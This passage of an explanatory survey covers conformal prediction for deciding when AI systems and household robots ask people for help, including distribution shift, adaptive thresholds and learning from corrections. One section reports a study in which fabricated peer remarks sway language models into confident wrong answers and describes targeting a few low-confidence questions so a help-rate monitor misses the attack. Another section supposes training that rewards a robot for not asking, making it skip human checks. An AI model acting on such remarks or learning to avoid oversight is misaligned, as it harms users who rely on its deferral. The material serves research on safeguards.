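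Straitouri and colleagues tested the idea with simulated choices. With ten labels, an expert and a model that were each right 70% of the time alone were right 87% of the time together. An expert who was right 90% of the time was no less accurate when working with a model that was right only 30% of the time, because the method then produced sets that left out very few labels.

The formal guarantee is much looser. With 1,200 past cases, it ensures with 95% certainty only that the chosen threshold is at most about 13 percentage points less accurate than the best one. The guarantee also relies on the scaling in step 2, which assumes that removing one label doesn't change how an expert chooses among the others. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that people have violated this assumption in many experiments.

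*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), by Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, later tested the restriction on people. Participants labeled images either strictly from the set or with an extra option, "Other", that let them choose from the remaining labels. They did better when restricted to the set, and also when the set was smaller.

High coverage helps to explain why. Suppose the sets contain the right label in 900 of 1,000 cases. An override can help only in the other 100, and if people rescue 40% of those, they gain 40 correct answers. If the option to override also leads them to abandon a right answer in 5% of the 900, they lose 45. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar imbalance in the study's data. When people could override the set, they chose the right label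 from outside it less often than they chose a wrong label when the set contained the right one.

This is a weak argument for restricting a robot's owner. Having to choose among wrong options leads to one more labelling error for an image labeller, but to an accident for an owner whose options are all unsafe. Answering "none of these" is also safer with a robot than in image labelling, because the robot can stop. Straitouri and colleagues themselves say that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

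### The best set for a particular person

With the usual scores, options enter the set in order of the model's confidence, even with a better choice of ε. De Toni and colleagues show with a small example that this order can be wrong for the person who has to choose.

In medical terms, suppose a model correctly gives disease A a probability of 0.40, B 0.35 and C 0.25. The doctor never confuses B with C but often mistakes either for A, and when the disease is A, the doctor guesses at random among the diseases in the set. If the set contains all three, the doctor is right in a third of the A cases and 60% of the B and C cases, for an overall accuracy of 49%. If the set contains only B and C, the doctor gets every B and C case right but misses every A case, for an overall accuracy of 60%. The doctor is therefore more accurate with the smaller set, even though its coverage is only 60%, compared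 with 100% for the full set.

No threshold on confidence can produce the set of B and C, because A always enters first. A program could instead use records of the doctor's past mistakes to compare every possible set, but the number of sets doubles with each extra option. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Even a close approximation is hard to guarantee. The difficulty barely matters for a robot with five options, which has only 31 sets to check, but 20 labels give over a million.

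For longer lists, they propose a greedy method.

1. Rank the options by the model's confidence.
2. Starting from an empty set, consider only the top option, then the top two, the top three and so on.
3. Each time, add these options one by one, always choosing the one that most improves the person's estimated accuracy.
4. Keep the best set found at any point.

This search passes through every set that a confidence threshold could produce, so by its own estimates it can't do worse than conformal prediction. In simulations it usually did better and came close to the best possible accuracy. But it gains nothing in the three-disease example, because A is the best single option, so the method adds A first and never tests B and C without it.

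The estimates need a record of the person's mistakes and a model whose confidences are true probabilities. The method also loses the coverage guarantee, since it may leave out a likely option on purpose. That could be acceptable for a labelling job, but it would be hard to defend a robot that hid the most likely action because its owner tends to misjudge it, if that action turned out to be right.

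Asking more people is another way to reduce human error. If three people are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) describes a program that chooses whose answers to count for each case. It ignores experts whose first answer falls outside the conformal set, and those whose record suggests they are more likely to be wrong than right. In simulations with recorded image labels, this did better than picking experts at random. The program's formulas also assume independent errors. People in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues tended to struggle with the same questions, so the benefit in practice may be smaller.

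### Unequal benefit across groups

Setting a separate threshold for each group of cases gives every group the same coverage, which researchers have proposed as a standard of fairness. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that when people made decisions with such sets, outcomes differed more between groups than with a single threshold for everyone. Making the sets equally large across groups reduced the differences.

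Set size may explain this. Suppose one group's sets contain two options and have 85% coverage, and raising coverage to 95% takes four options. Someone who always recognizes the right option when it is listed goes from 85% to 95% accuracy, but someone who picks from the list at random drops from 43% to 24%. The group for which the model works worst gets the longest lists, and people who are unsure of the answer have the most trouble with them. Separate thresholds may still be right for dangerous household tasks, because the owner usually knows what they want and a missed option can cause damage. But the owner can't judge the thresholds by coverage alone.

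A model's weaknesses can also make the people who use it less accurate. In the object task of the 2024 trial, the model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones. People who saw its prediction sets tended to do worse on these objects than people who had no help.

### Whether a set is the right thing to show

All these experiments count right answers, but people usually need to decide what to do. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), Jessica Hullman and colleagues argue that prediction sets are poorly suited to decisions because there is no single best way to use one. Someone with accurate probabilities can choose the action with the best average result. A person given only a set can't calculate this, because the set doesn't show how likely each of its members is and its coverage is an average over many cases.

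Suppose someone wants to heat soup in a bowl that may not be safe for the microwave. Using the microwave is worth 10 points if the bowl is safe and −100 if it isn't, while using the stove is worth 6 either way. If the bowl has a 2% chance of being unsafe, the microwave averages 7.8 points and is the better choice. At 10%, it averages −1, and the stove is better. A prediction set that contains both "safe" and "unsafe" looks the same in both situations.

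The comparison is somewhat unfair to sets, because most models can't supply accurate probabilities. But showing imperfect confidences can still help. In the photo experiment, the ten suggestions with confidences beat the sets on easy distorted photos, by 86% to 80%.

People who mainly want to avoid bad outcomes can also follow a clear rule. Shayan Kiyani and colleagues showed in 2025 that prediction sets suit such people, and *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends their rule. The person finds each action's worst result among the outcomes in the set, then chooses the action whose worst result is best. If the set contains "safe" and "unsafe", the person chooses the stove, because its worst result is 6 and the microwave's is −100. If the set contains only "safe", the person chooses the microwave, because it gives 10 and the stove gives 6. Whenever the set contains the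 true outcome, which happens in at least a share 1−ε of cases, the result is at least as good as the worst result the person found for the chosen action.

The rule can be too cautious, because it means using the stove even when the bowl has only a 2% chance of being unsafe. It can also be too risky, because it takes no account of outcomes outside the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses the second problem by deriving the sets and the decision rule together from the worst average loss that the coverage guarantee allows. Suppose the set in the soup example contains only "safe" and has 90% coverage for bowls like this one. At worst, the bowl is then unsafe 10% of the time and the microwave is worth −1, so the person should use the stove. The microwave becomes the better choice only if this worst-case chance, ε, is below about 3.6%.

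The 2026 extension of Kiyani's rule gives each action its own set of possible outcomes, which is useful when the outcome depends on the action. It treats an empty set as the best possible result, to avoid extra mathematical assumptions. A system that followed this literally would favour an action for which no outcome passed the threshold, whereas a robot that acts only when its set has exactly one member would ask for help if the set were empty.

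These rules address the complaint that nobody knows what to do with a prediction set, at least for people who can put a value on each result. However, the coverage they rely on still holds only on average. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) acknowledges that conformal methods have had less practical impact than their theory suggests. It proposes controlling the effects of the resulting decisions directly, because prediction sets are almost never the end goal.

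### Building the set together

So far the model has made the list and the person has chosen from it. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) reverse the order in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*. The person first lists the answers they consider plausible. The model then removes unlikely ones and adds any the person seems to have overlooked.

The program uses two confidence thresholds, a lenient one for keeping the person's answers and usually a stricter one for adding others. In an invented example, a doctor lists flu and a cold, and the model gives flu a confidence of 0.45, Covid-19 0.35 and a cold 0.04. If the program keeps listed answers at 0.10 or above and adds others at 0.30 or above, it keeps flu, drops the cold and adds Covid-19.

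The program finds the thresholds by dividing the calibration cases according to whether the person's list contained the right answer, then applying the usual conformal formula to each part. The first threshold limits how often the program removes a right answer that the person listed, which Noorani and colleagues call counterfactual harm. The second guarantees a minimum rate at which the program adds a right answer that the person missed. If the person's lists contain the right answer in 80% of cases, and the program keeps 95% of those answers and adds 70% of the missed ones, the final sets contain the right answer in 90% of cases (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7).

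Calibration takes longer with a careful expert because it relies on cases in which the expert missed the answer. To guarantee that it recovers 90% of missed answers, the program needs at least nine such cases, and an expert who misses one case in 20 would have to work through about 180 to produce them. With fewer than nine misses, the program could keep the guarantee only by adding every answer that the expert left out.

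In tests on image labelling, medical diagnosis and numerical prediction, Noorani and colleagues could set the two limits so that the joint sets had higher coverage than the person's or the model's own sets, were smaller, or both. When a joint set contains more than one answer, someone still has to choose between them, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

People may also change their lists once they know what the program tends to add. A doctor might stop listing common diseases because the program always supplies them. The old calibration cases then no longer represent the new ones, so Noorani and colleagues offer a version that adjusts the thresholds after every case. With an ε of 0.05, removing a right answer from a person's list loosens the first threshold by 19 times as much as keeping one tightens it. The two effects balance when the program removes one in 20 of the right answers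 that people list.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to conversations. The person sends a list and a message, the program replies with its own, and they repeat this until the person stops. Calibrating on old conversations wouldn't work here, because each reply can influence what the person lists next.

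The user has to define harm. Their rule might require the program to keep the right answer if it is on the person's current list, if it was on the person's last two lists, or if it has been on any of the person's lists so far. The last version protects a right answer that the person has dropped, but it can make the program's lists longer. A conversation counts as a failure if the program breaks the rule in any round.

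The limits are shares of all conversations, so the guarantee on recovering missed answers is weaker than it looks. If the program is allowed to leave a missed answer uncorrected in 10% of conversations, and the person misses the answer in 20%, the program can leave half of the misses uncorrected.

The researchers tested the method on medical diagnosis, with a language model playing the person, and on picture puzzles with real people recruited online. The failure rates stayed within the limits even as behaviour changed, and tightening or loosening the limits changed people's accuracy in the expected direction. Both versions that adjust as they go need the true answer after every case. That answer is available immediately for a puzzle, but a doctor may not learn it until months later, if ever.

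## When does the guarantee stop holding?

The coverage guarantee applies only while new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, and several ordinary events can break that exchangeability. The most obvious is a move to a new home. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, list new environments among the causes of distribution shift. If an owner records 400 examples in a flat with one drawer, the robot can learn little from them about a house with six.

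People also change what they want. In a robot experiment in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), a person first wiped away a drawn line with a straight stroke and later switched to a zigzag. The right action changed even though the table and the sponge stayed the same.

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) adds model retraining to the list. An update can lower coverage even if it makes the model more accurate. Suppose the old model ranks the right option first in 70% of tasks, and lower but still above the threshold in another 20%. The new model ranks it first in 85% and gives it almost no confidence in the rest. If the threshold stays the same, coverage falls from 90% to 85%.

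The robot's own actions can cause a shift too. KnowNo allows for this within a job because it calibrates on whole jobs, but one job can also affect the next. If the robot keeps putting bowls in a different cupboard, or the owner learns to phrase instructions more clearly, later jobs will differ from those in the calibration set.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) notes that a shift can raise coverage if the new cases are more predictable, and that nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will rise or fall without further assumptions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang and colleagues calibrated a robot planner in a simulated world of keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on 80 missions with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. It planned 98% of them correctly, against a target of 95%. The new missions may have been easier, since the share completed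 without asking a question rose from 50% to 72%.

### Lower coverage without more questions

Suppose calibration in the old home set the threshold at 0.58, so an option needs a confidence of at least 0.42. The table shows three types of task and how many of each the robot meets per 100 tasks. The numbers are invented.

| Type of task | Confidence in right option | Strongest wrong option | Robot | Old home | New home |
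|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.03 | acts correctly | 60 | 45 |
| Ambiguous | 0.42 | 0.46 | asks | 30 | 30 |
| Misjudged | 0.05 | 0.90 | acts wrongly | 10 | 25 |

The family in the new home uses the bottom drawer for things that the model expects in the top one, so the model now misjudges 15 tasks that used to be clear. The average score of the right option rises from 0.33 to 0.46, but the threshold stays at 0.58, so coverage falls from 90% to 75%.

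The robot still asks for help on about 30 of every 100 tasks. Of the 70 it does alone, it now gets 25 wrong instead of 10, so its error rate on those tasks rises from 14% to 36%. An owner who only counts the questions would not notice the change. Recalibrating in the new home would raise the threshold to 0.95, and the robot would then ask for help on about 55 of every 100 tasks.

### Pressure from other models

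A shift can also come from text that other models add to the conversation. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) tested four open models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions about school science and common misconceptions. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers used those answers to set the threshold. They then showed each model the question again, followed by six invented remarks from other models, all naming the same wrong option.

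Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. With a target of 95% it fell to 86%, and with a target of 99% it didn't fall, because the threshold was so loose that the sets excluded hardly anything. Giving one of the speakers a title such as "lab supervisor" made almost no difference. When the speakers disagreed or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, unanimous wrong remarks lowered coverage to 70%.

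The models differed greatly in how easily the remarks swayed them. The table gives the results with a separate 90% threshold for each model.

| Model | Answers that flipped | Average drop in confidence in the right answer | Coverage under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 0.75 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 0.38 | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 0.23 | 74% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 0.15 | 90% |

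Qwen and Gemma were about equally confident when they answered alone but differed in resistance, so confidence beforehand did not predict resistance. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, was the most confident, and its coverage fell to 63%.

Hu and Su also combined the four models by averaging their probabilities. Pressure lowered the combined system's coverage to 76% overall, and to 47% on the tenth of questions where the right answer had only just passed the threshold. An attacker can find vulnerable questions without knowing the right answers, by choosing those where the system's confidence is lowest. When the researchers attacked only the 10% of questions with the lowest confidence, coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

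They then let the combined system act on singletons and ask a person otherwise, a rule that Mengdie Flora Wang and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2026 for groups of debating models. The system answered 45% of questions alone without pressure, but only 9% with pressure on every question. So, unlike the robot in the new home, it asked far more often under pressure. Someone watching the help rate would notice such an attack, but could easily miss one that put pressure on only a tenth of the questions.

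Asking a person more often didn't prevent all the damage. In a typical test of 150 questions, pressure changed the system's top answer from right to wrong on 64. On about eight of these, the prediction set contained only the wrong answer, so the system gave it without asking. The system answered only about 14 questions without asking, so more than half of those answers were the attacker's. The larger Qwen model on its own gave the wrong answer without asking on 71% of the questions that flipped.

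Two of the remedies Hu and Su tried reduced these errors, but both made the sets larger and left the system to act alone on very few questions.

| Combined system under pressure | Average set size, of 4 | Questions answered alone | Flipped questions answered wrongly without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, ε = 0.10 | 2.4 | 9.2% | 12.1% |
| Stricter threshold, ε = 0.05 | 3.3 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
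| Threshold calibrated under pressure | 3.1 | 3.6% | 2.6% |

Calibrating under pressure brought coverage back to 90%, but it requires examples of the attack and knowledge of which questions the attacker will choose. A defender who knew that could remove the false remarks. Separate thresholds for each model left coverage well below target for three of the four, as the earlier table shows. Another nonconformity score eliminated the wrong singletons, but only because it kept almost every option in every set. With that score, the system acted alone on 4.5% of questions even without pressure.

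Hu and Su recommend measuring how often false remarks flip a model's answers before choosing that model, because the models' ranking on this measure stayed mostly the same across types of task. They also advise against letting a system act alone on singletons if others can influence it with such remarks. They made up all the remarks themselves and did not attack a deployed system. The models they tested are also much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the size of the effect in current agents is uncertain.

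### Inputs designed to mislead

An attacker who can alter the input, such as a photo or an instruction, can try to shrink or enlarge the prediction set. Raising the model's confidence in one wrong option can push the others below the cut-off, so that the system acts without asking. Spreading the confidence over many options makes the system ask constantly.

The photo experiment described earlier shows that blur, snow and frost can easily make sets larger. The researchers added these effects to imitate unfamiliar conditions, not to attack the system.

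Subhankar Ghosh and colleagues developed a form of conformal prediction in 2023 that is meant to withstand small changes to the input. A simple way to do this is to add a safety margin to the threshold. If an attacker can raise the right option's score by at most 0.1, raising the threshold by 0.1 preserves coverage. In the two-bowl example, the threshold would go from 0.79 to 0.89, and an option would need a confidence of only 0.11 to stay in the set. More options would then stay in the sets, so the system would ask more questions. The margin also has to be at least as large as the change in score that the attack can cause. A margin large enough to cover the average drop of 0.75 in the smaller Qwen model would keep every option in every set.

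### Giving some calibration cases more weight

If the user knows how the mix of cases has changed, they can correct for it without collecting new answers. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to do this, called weighted conformal prediction. It applies to covariate shift, in which some kinds of input become more or less common but the right answer to each input stays the same.

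Each calibration case gets a weight equal to the probability of its input in the new setting divided by that input's probability in the old one. The threshold is the lowest score for which calibration cases scoring at or below it hold at least 1−ε of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is treated as infinite.

Suppose tasks involving heat make up 10 of 100 calibration cases but half of all tasks in the new home. Each heat case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The ten heat cases carry half the total weight, so the threshold depends heavily on their scores. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 36, so the 100 weighted cases are about as informative as 36 unweighted ones.

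Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a 90% coverage target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of new measurements without a shift and 82.2% with one. Using the correct weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, though coverage varied more from one calibration set to another.

The researchers had created the shift themselves, so they knew the correct weights. A robot's owner would have to estimate them from many new tasks, and no weight can help with a kind of task that never appeared in calibration. Weighting also can't correct for a change in what people want. If the new family means the bottom drawer when it says "the drawer", the instruction is the same but the right answer is different. Weighting failed for a related reason in the study by Hu and Su. The questions were the same with and without pressure, so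 every weight was 1. Treating the false remarks as part of the input wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker could change them after the defender had estimated the weights.

### How far coverage can fall

Barber and colleagues proved a limit on the loss of coverage that needs no assumption about the kind of shift. For each calibration case i, let d_i measure how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if that case and the new one traded places. It is 0 if the trade makes no difference, and at most 1. Then

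coverage ≥ 1 − ε − (w₁d₁ + … + w_N d_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N + 1),

where each w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses before seeing the data. Ordinary conformal prediction sets them all to 1.

For independent cases, d is at most 2v − v². Here v is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the old setting and its probability in the new one. In the example of the two homes, v is 0.15, because the share of misjudged tasks rose from 10% to 25%. The formula therefore limits the loss to about 28 percentage points, which puts coverage at 62% or more, compared with the actual 75%.

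A user who expects gradual change can give older cases less weight, for instance by counting each case 1% less than the next newer one. Recent cases probably resemble the new one more closely, so this reduces the possible loss of coverage. The guarantee still holds in full if there was no shift, whereas the weighting for covariate shift can lower coverage even then if the weights are estimated wrongly.

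Low weights make the sets larger. If each case counts 10% less than the next newer one, the total weight of all past cases stays below nine, however many there are. With ε = 0.1, that is too little to set a finite threshold, so the robot asks every time. The user also rarely knows d, so the formula shows how damage grows with the size of a shift but rarely gives a usable figure.

### Adjusting the threshold after every task

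Online methods adjust to a shift without any knowledge of its size or cause. Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, which changes the working error level after every case:

new level = old level + γ × (ε − miss).

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right option and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working error level, which raises the threshold. After several misses the level can fall below zero, and the set then includes every option.

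Angelopoulos and colleagues simplified this to quantile tracking, which moves the threshold itself:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (miss − ε).

With ε = 0.1 and a step size η of 0.1, the threshold rises by 0.09 after a miss and falls by 0.01 otherwise. The table shows the threshold over five tasks, starting from its value in the two-bowl example.

| Task | Threshold | Confidence an option needs | Score of right option | Right option in set? | New threshold |
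|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.60 | yes | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.95 | no | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.90 | no | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.92 | yes | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.30 | yes | 0.94 |

A fixed threshold of 0.79 would also have missed the right option in the fourth task.

One miss moves the threshold as far as nine hits move it back. Since the threshold can't drift far outside the range of possible scores, the miss rate must settle at about one in ten. For scores between 0 and 1, the miss rate over T tasks differs from the target ε by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), even if someone chooses the tasks to cause trouble. After 1,000 tasks with η = 0.1, it is between 8.9% and 11.1%. After 100 tasks it could be as high as 21%, and after five the formula gives no useful limit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee concerns the long run, while robots typically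 work for a limited time.

The step size determines how quickly the system recovers from a shift. In the new home, the threshold has to rise from 0.58 to 0.95. With a step size of 0.1, this takes about 25 tasks, including six misses, but with 0.01 it takes about 250 tasks and 60 misses. However, a large step size makes the threshold fluctuate, so the robot alternates between asking too much and too little. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address this problem.

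Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive conformal inference on 12 stocks, predicting how much their prices would fluctuate. Over two-year periods, its coverage stayed close to the 90% target, whereas a fixed error level failed badly on some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Past prices are public, so every prediction could be checked after it was made, but a robot gets no such feedback on an action that nobody checks.

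### No promise about the next action

A method can meet its target on average over the long run without being reliable at any given moment. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives an extreme example, a program that ignores the data. It meets the target even though each set it produces is useless. The same is true of the trivial method described earlier, which keeps every option 90% of the time and none otherwise.

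Quantile tracking does use the data, but a run of successes makes it less cautious. Suppose the robot starts at a threshold of 0.79 and the next 21 sets all contain the right option. The threshold falls to 0.58, so an option now needs a confidence of at least 0.42 to stay in the set. If the robot then meets the two-bowl scene, with 0.44 for the plastic bowl and 0.41 for the metal one, only the plastic bowl stays in. The robot heats it without asking, although it would have asked about the same scene 21 tasks earlier.

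Later successes offset a wrong action in the average, but they don't undo what the robot did in the kitchen. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a method would need infinitely large prediction sets to guarantee coverage for a particular task without any assumptions. A robot using such a method would have to ask a person every time.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method whose coverage stays close to the target over any local stretch of time. A user may also want the number of misses never to exceed its limit, even by chance. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that this stricter guarantee can require larger prediction sets.

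### Training that rewards not asking

A developer can finetune the model so that it asks for help less often. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective. The penalty applies when the prediction set contains the right action and at least one wrong one, and it grows as the highest-scoring wrong action rises further above the cut-off. The model then asked for help on 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary finetuning, and 98.7% of missions had correct plans with either method.

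The guarantee still holds after this training because calibration comes afterwards. If the training has made the model too confident, its wrong answers produce high scores in the calibration set, which raises the threshold. In these tests, even if all the failures had occurred in missions where the model didn't ask a question, the error rate among those missions would have been 2.6%, compared with 3.2% after ordinary finetuning.

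That protection is lost if training continues after the threshold is set. Suppose a developer keeps training a household robot's model on ratings from users, who score the robot lower when it interrupts them. The model's ratings could improve if its confidence in the two-bowl scene shifted from 0.44 and 0.41 to 0.70 and 0.15. The model would have no more information about which bowl the person meant, but the robot would stop asking because only one bowl would still be above the old threshold of 0.21.

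Frequent recalibration would correct this only if the model behaved the same way during calibration as in use. If the reward for not asking applied only in homes, the model might learn to be more confident there than in the calibration scenes. The threshold would then be too low for homes, just as thresholds calibrated on solo answers were too low for models under peer pressure.

*CoFineLLM* does not test this possibility, because Wang and colleagues calibrated after training and never rewarded the model for avoiding questions once it was in use. Their penalty also applies mainly when the right action is already in the prediction set, whereas an annoyed user may rate any question poorly, including one that would have prevented a mistake.

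## Can the system learn from the answers?

If a robot asks which bowl to heat and the person says "the plastic one", the answer has three possible uses. The robot can use it to choose the right bowl for the present task. A program can also use it to calculate the nonconformity score of the right option, here 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, and adjust the threshold. Finally, a program can retrain the model on the answer, or store the answer for the model to look up, so that the robot behaves differently in later tasks.

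Most conformal systems use a person's answer only for the current task. KnowNo changes neither its model nor its threshold after an answer, so it could ask the same person about the same two bowls every evening. One advantage is that a mistaken answer spoils only one task, whereas a robot that learns from the answer may repeat the mistake with more confidence and without asking.

### Answers that arrive only sometimes

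Quantile tracking, the online method that raises the threshold after a miss and lowers it after a hit, needs the right answer after every task. A household robot usually gets the right answer only when it asks, and updating the threshold on those answers alone can do harm.

In the earlier example of a move to a new home, the robot acted without asking on 70 of every 100 tasks, getting 45 right and 25 wrong. It asked about the other 30, in which the right option had a confidence of 0.42 and a wrong one 0.46. Every answer counts as a hit because the right option was in the set, although coverage over all tasks is only 75%. With ε and the step size both at 0.1, a single answer lowers the threshold from 0.58 to 0.57. An option then needs a confidence of 0.43, so the right option drops out and the robot carries out the wrong one. It now asks about nothing, receives no more answers, and gets 55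 of every 100 tasks wrong.

Real tasks vary more than this, so the threshold would fall more gradually and might settle. If it did, 10% of the cases the robot asks about would be misses, but the miss rate among all cases could be much higher.

Zhao and colleagues solve this with intermittent quantile tracking. Their method requires every task to have some known chance p of producing an answer, including the tasks on which the robot wouldn't ask, for instance because a person sometimes steps in unasked. When an answer arrives,

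new threshold = old threshold + (η / p) × (miss − ε),

and otherwise the threshold stays where it is. Apart from p, the symbols mean the same as in ordinary quantile tracking.

Dividing by p makes each answer also count for similar tasks that produced no answer. Suppose the robot asks about 50 of 100 tasks, and a person steps in at random on one in five of the other 50. There are ten misses, all on tasks where the robot didn't ask. The robot gets 60 answers with about two misses, a rate of 3%. If the ten answers it didn't ask for count five times each, the total is ten misses in 100, which is correct. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) traces this correction to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which statisticians use when some data are missing.

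The correction makes the threshold move in larger steps. With η and ε at 0.1 and a one-in-five chance of an answer, a miss raises the threshold by 0.45 instead of 0.09, and a hit lowers it by 0.05 instead of 0.01. Zhao and colleagues saw this effect when they predicted Amazon's share price while revealing only 10% of the true prices. With a small or medium step size, the method kept coverage near its target with fairly narrow intervals, but with a large one the intervals could become very wide.

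For scores between 0 and 1 and a constant p, the miss rate over T tasks differs from ε by at most 1/(ηT) + 1/(pT). With η = 0.1, the maximum difference after 1,000 tasks is 1.1 percentage points if every task produces an answer, 1.5 if one in five does, and 11 if one in 100 does. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) derives a limit of the same form for losses other than a simple miss. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) adds a way to use prior knowledge about the scores while keeping the long-run coverage.

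Zhao and colleagues' limit can hold only on average over which answers happen to arrive, though they state it as if it held in every run. It can't hold in every run because the threshold stays where it started when nobody answers.

### Learning from an expert's corrections

A robot can learn a task by imitating recorded demonstrations, but the recordings show only the situations the expert encountered. A small error puts the robot in a situation the expert never faced, where it makes a larger error. In 2011, Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot carries out the task itself, an expert gives the right action for every situation it reached, and a program adds these corrections to the training data and retrains the model.

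Correcting every situation takes a lot of an expert's time, so in later versions the expert corrects only some of them. Zhao and colleagues built one such version, ConformalDAgger, which uses intermittent quantile tracking to decide when the robot should ask.

1. The model predicts the robot's next movement.
2. A program puts an interval around the prediction in each direction. The interval should contain the expert's movement in a share 1−ε of cases.
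3. If the interval is wider than a fixed cut-off, the robot asks and the expert takes over. Otherwise the robot makes its own movement, although the expert may still step in.
4. Whenever the expert acts, the program checks whether the expert's movement was inside the interval and adjusts the margins.
5. After each round of tasks, the program adds the expert's movements to the training data and retrains the model.

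The arm can move to any of countless positions, which can't be listed as options, so the interval takes the place of the prediction set. A narrow interval is like a set with one option, because its movements are nearly the same, and a wide interval is like a set with several.

An important difference from KnowNo is that the program adds the same margins to every prediction, so at any given moment the interval is equally wide whatever the robot sees. A scene with two bowls would not widen it. The robot asks because recent corrections fell outside the interval, so someone has to correct it unasked before it starts to ask.

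### When the expert changes goals

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that carries a cup to where a simulated expert wants it. The first model learned from ten demonstrations. The robot then worked through 15 rounds of two tasks each, with retraining after every round. The expert stepped in at random on 20% of steps and always answered when the robot asked. From the fifth round on, the expert wanted the cup somewhere else.

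The comparison was with EnsembleDAgger, which asks when several copies of the model disagree and a second program also predicts that the robot's movement will differ from the expert's. The table shows averages over five repetitions.

| After the change of goal | ConformalDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with expert help, in the round of the change | about 60% | about 30% |
| Highest miss rate | 0.4 | 1.0 |
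| Miss rate after further rounds | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Before the change, the expert had acted on about 20% of steps with ConformalDAgger, almost always without being asked. The extra corrections after the change gave the next model more to learn from, and its movements were closer to the expert's. The ensemble probably asked less because its members had all learned from demonstrations of the old goal, so their predictions of where the cup should go agreed. A miss rate of 1.0 means the expert's movement was never inside the ensemble's interval, which Zhao and colleagues had set at three standard deviations.

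ConformalDAgger had an advantage over EnsembleDAgger only when the expert's goal changed. It did about as well as EnsembleDAgger when the goal stayed the same or when only the robot's starting position changed. When the goal moved in three small steps, ConformalDAgger asked the expert for help more often than EnsembleDAgger only at the second step, but its miss rate was lower throughout.

The whiteboard test used a real robot arm and a person with a virtual-reality controller. The model had learned a straight wiping stroke from 50 demonstrations, and the person switched to a zigzag. The robot did the task 25 times before retraining, and the interface handed control to the person at random 20% of the time. With the zigzag, the interval grew wide enough about halfway through a wipe for the robot to ask for help. It asked for about 35 time steps in total, and less often when the person kept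 to the straight stroke.

After retraining, the robot wiped in a more distinct zigzag than with EnsembleDAgger. Zhao and colleagues judged this from the sponge's paths and did not measure a success rate. The random handovers also provided corrections that a real owner might not. If the owner were in another room, no one would correct the robot, and it would keep wiping in straight strokes if its interval was still narrow.

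### What the interval promises

The guarantee covers only how often, in the long run, the interval contains the expert's movement. In the cup experiment, the program reset the margins at the start of each round, and a round lasted at most 200 steps, which is short for a long-run guarantee.

The guarantee also does not cover when the robot asks. Zhao and colleagues chose the cut-off on the interval's width by hand, so that the robot asked only a few questions in the first round. With half their cut-off, the robot asked on 70 to 80% of steps before anything had changed. With three times their cut-off, the robot could fail to detect the change and depend entirely on corrections it had not asked for. Results varied little between these extremes.

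Lowering ε widens the interval, so the robot asks more often, as in KnowNo. But no formula connects ε and the cut-off to the share of wrong movements the robot makes alone.

### Corrections kept in a memory

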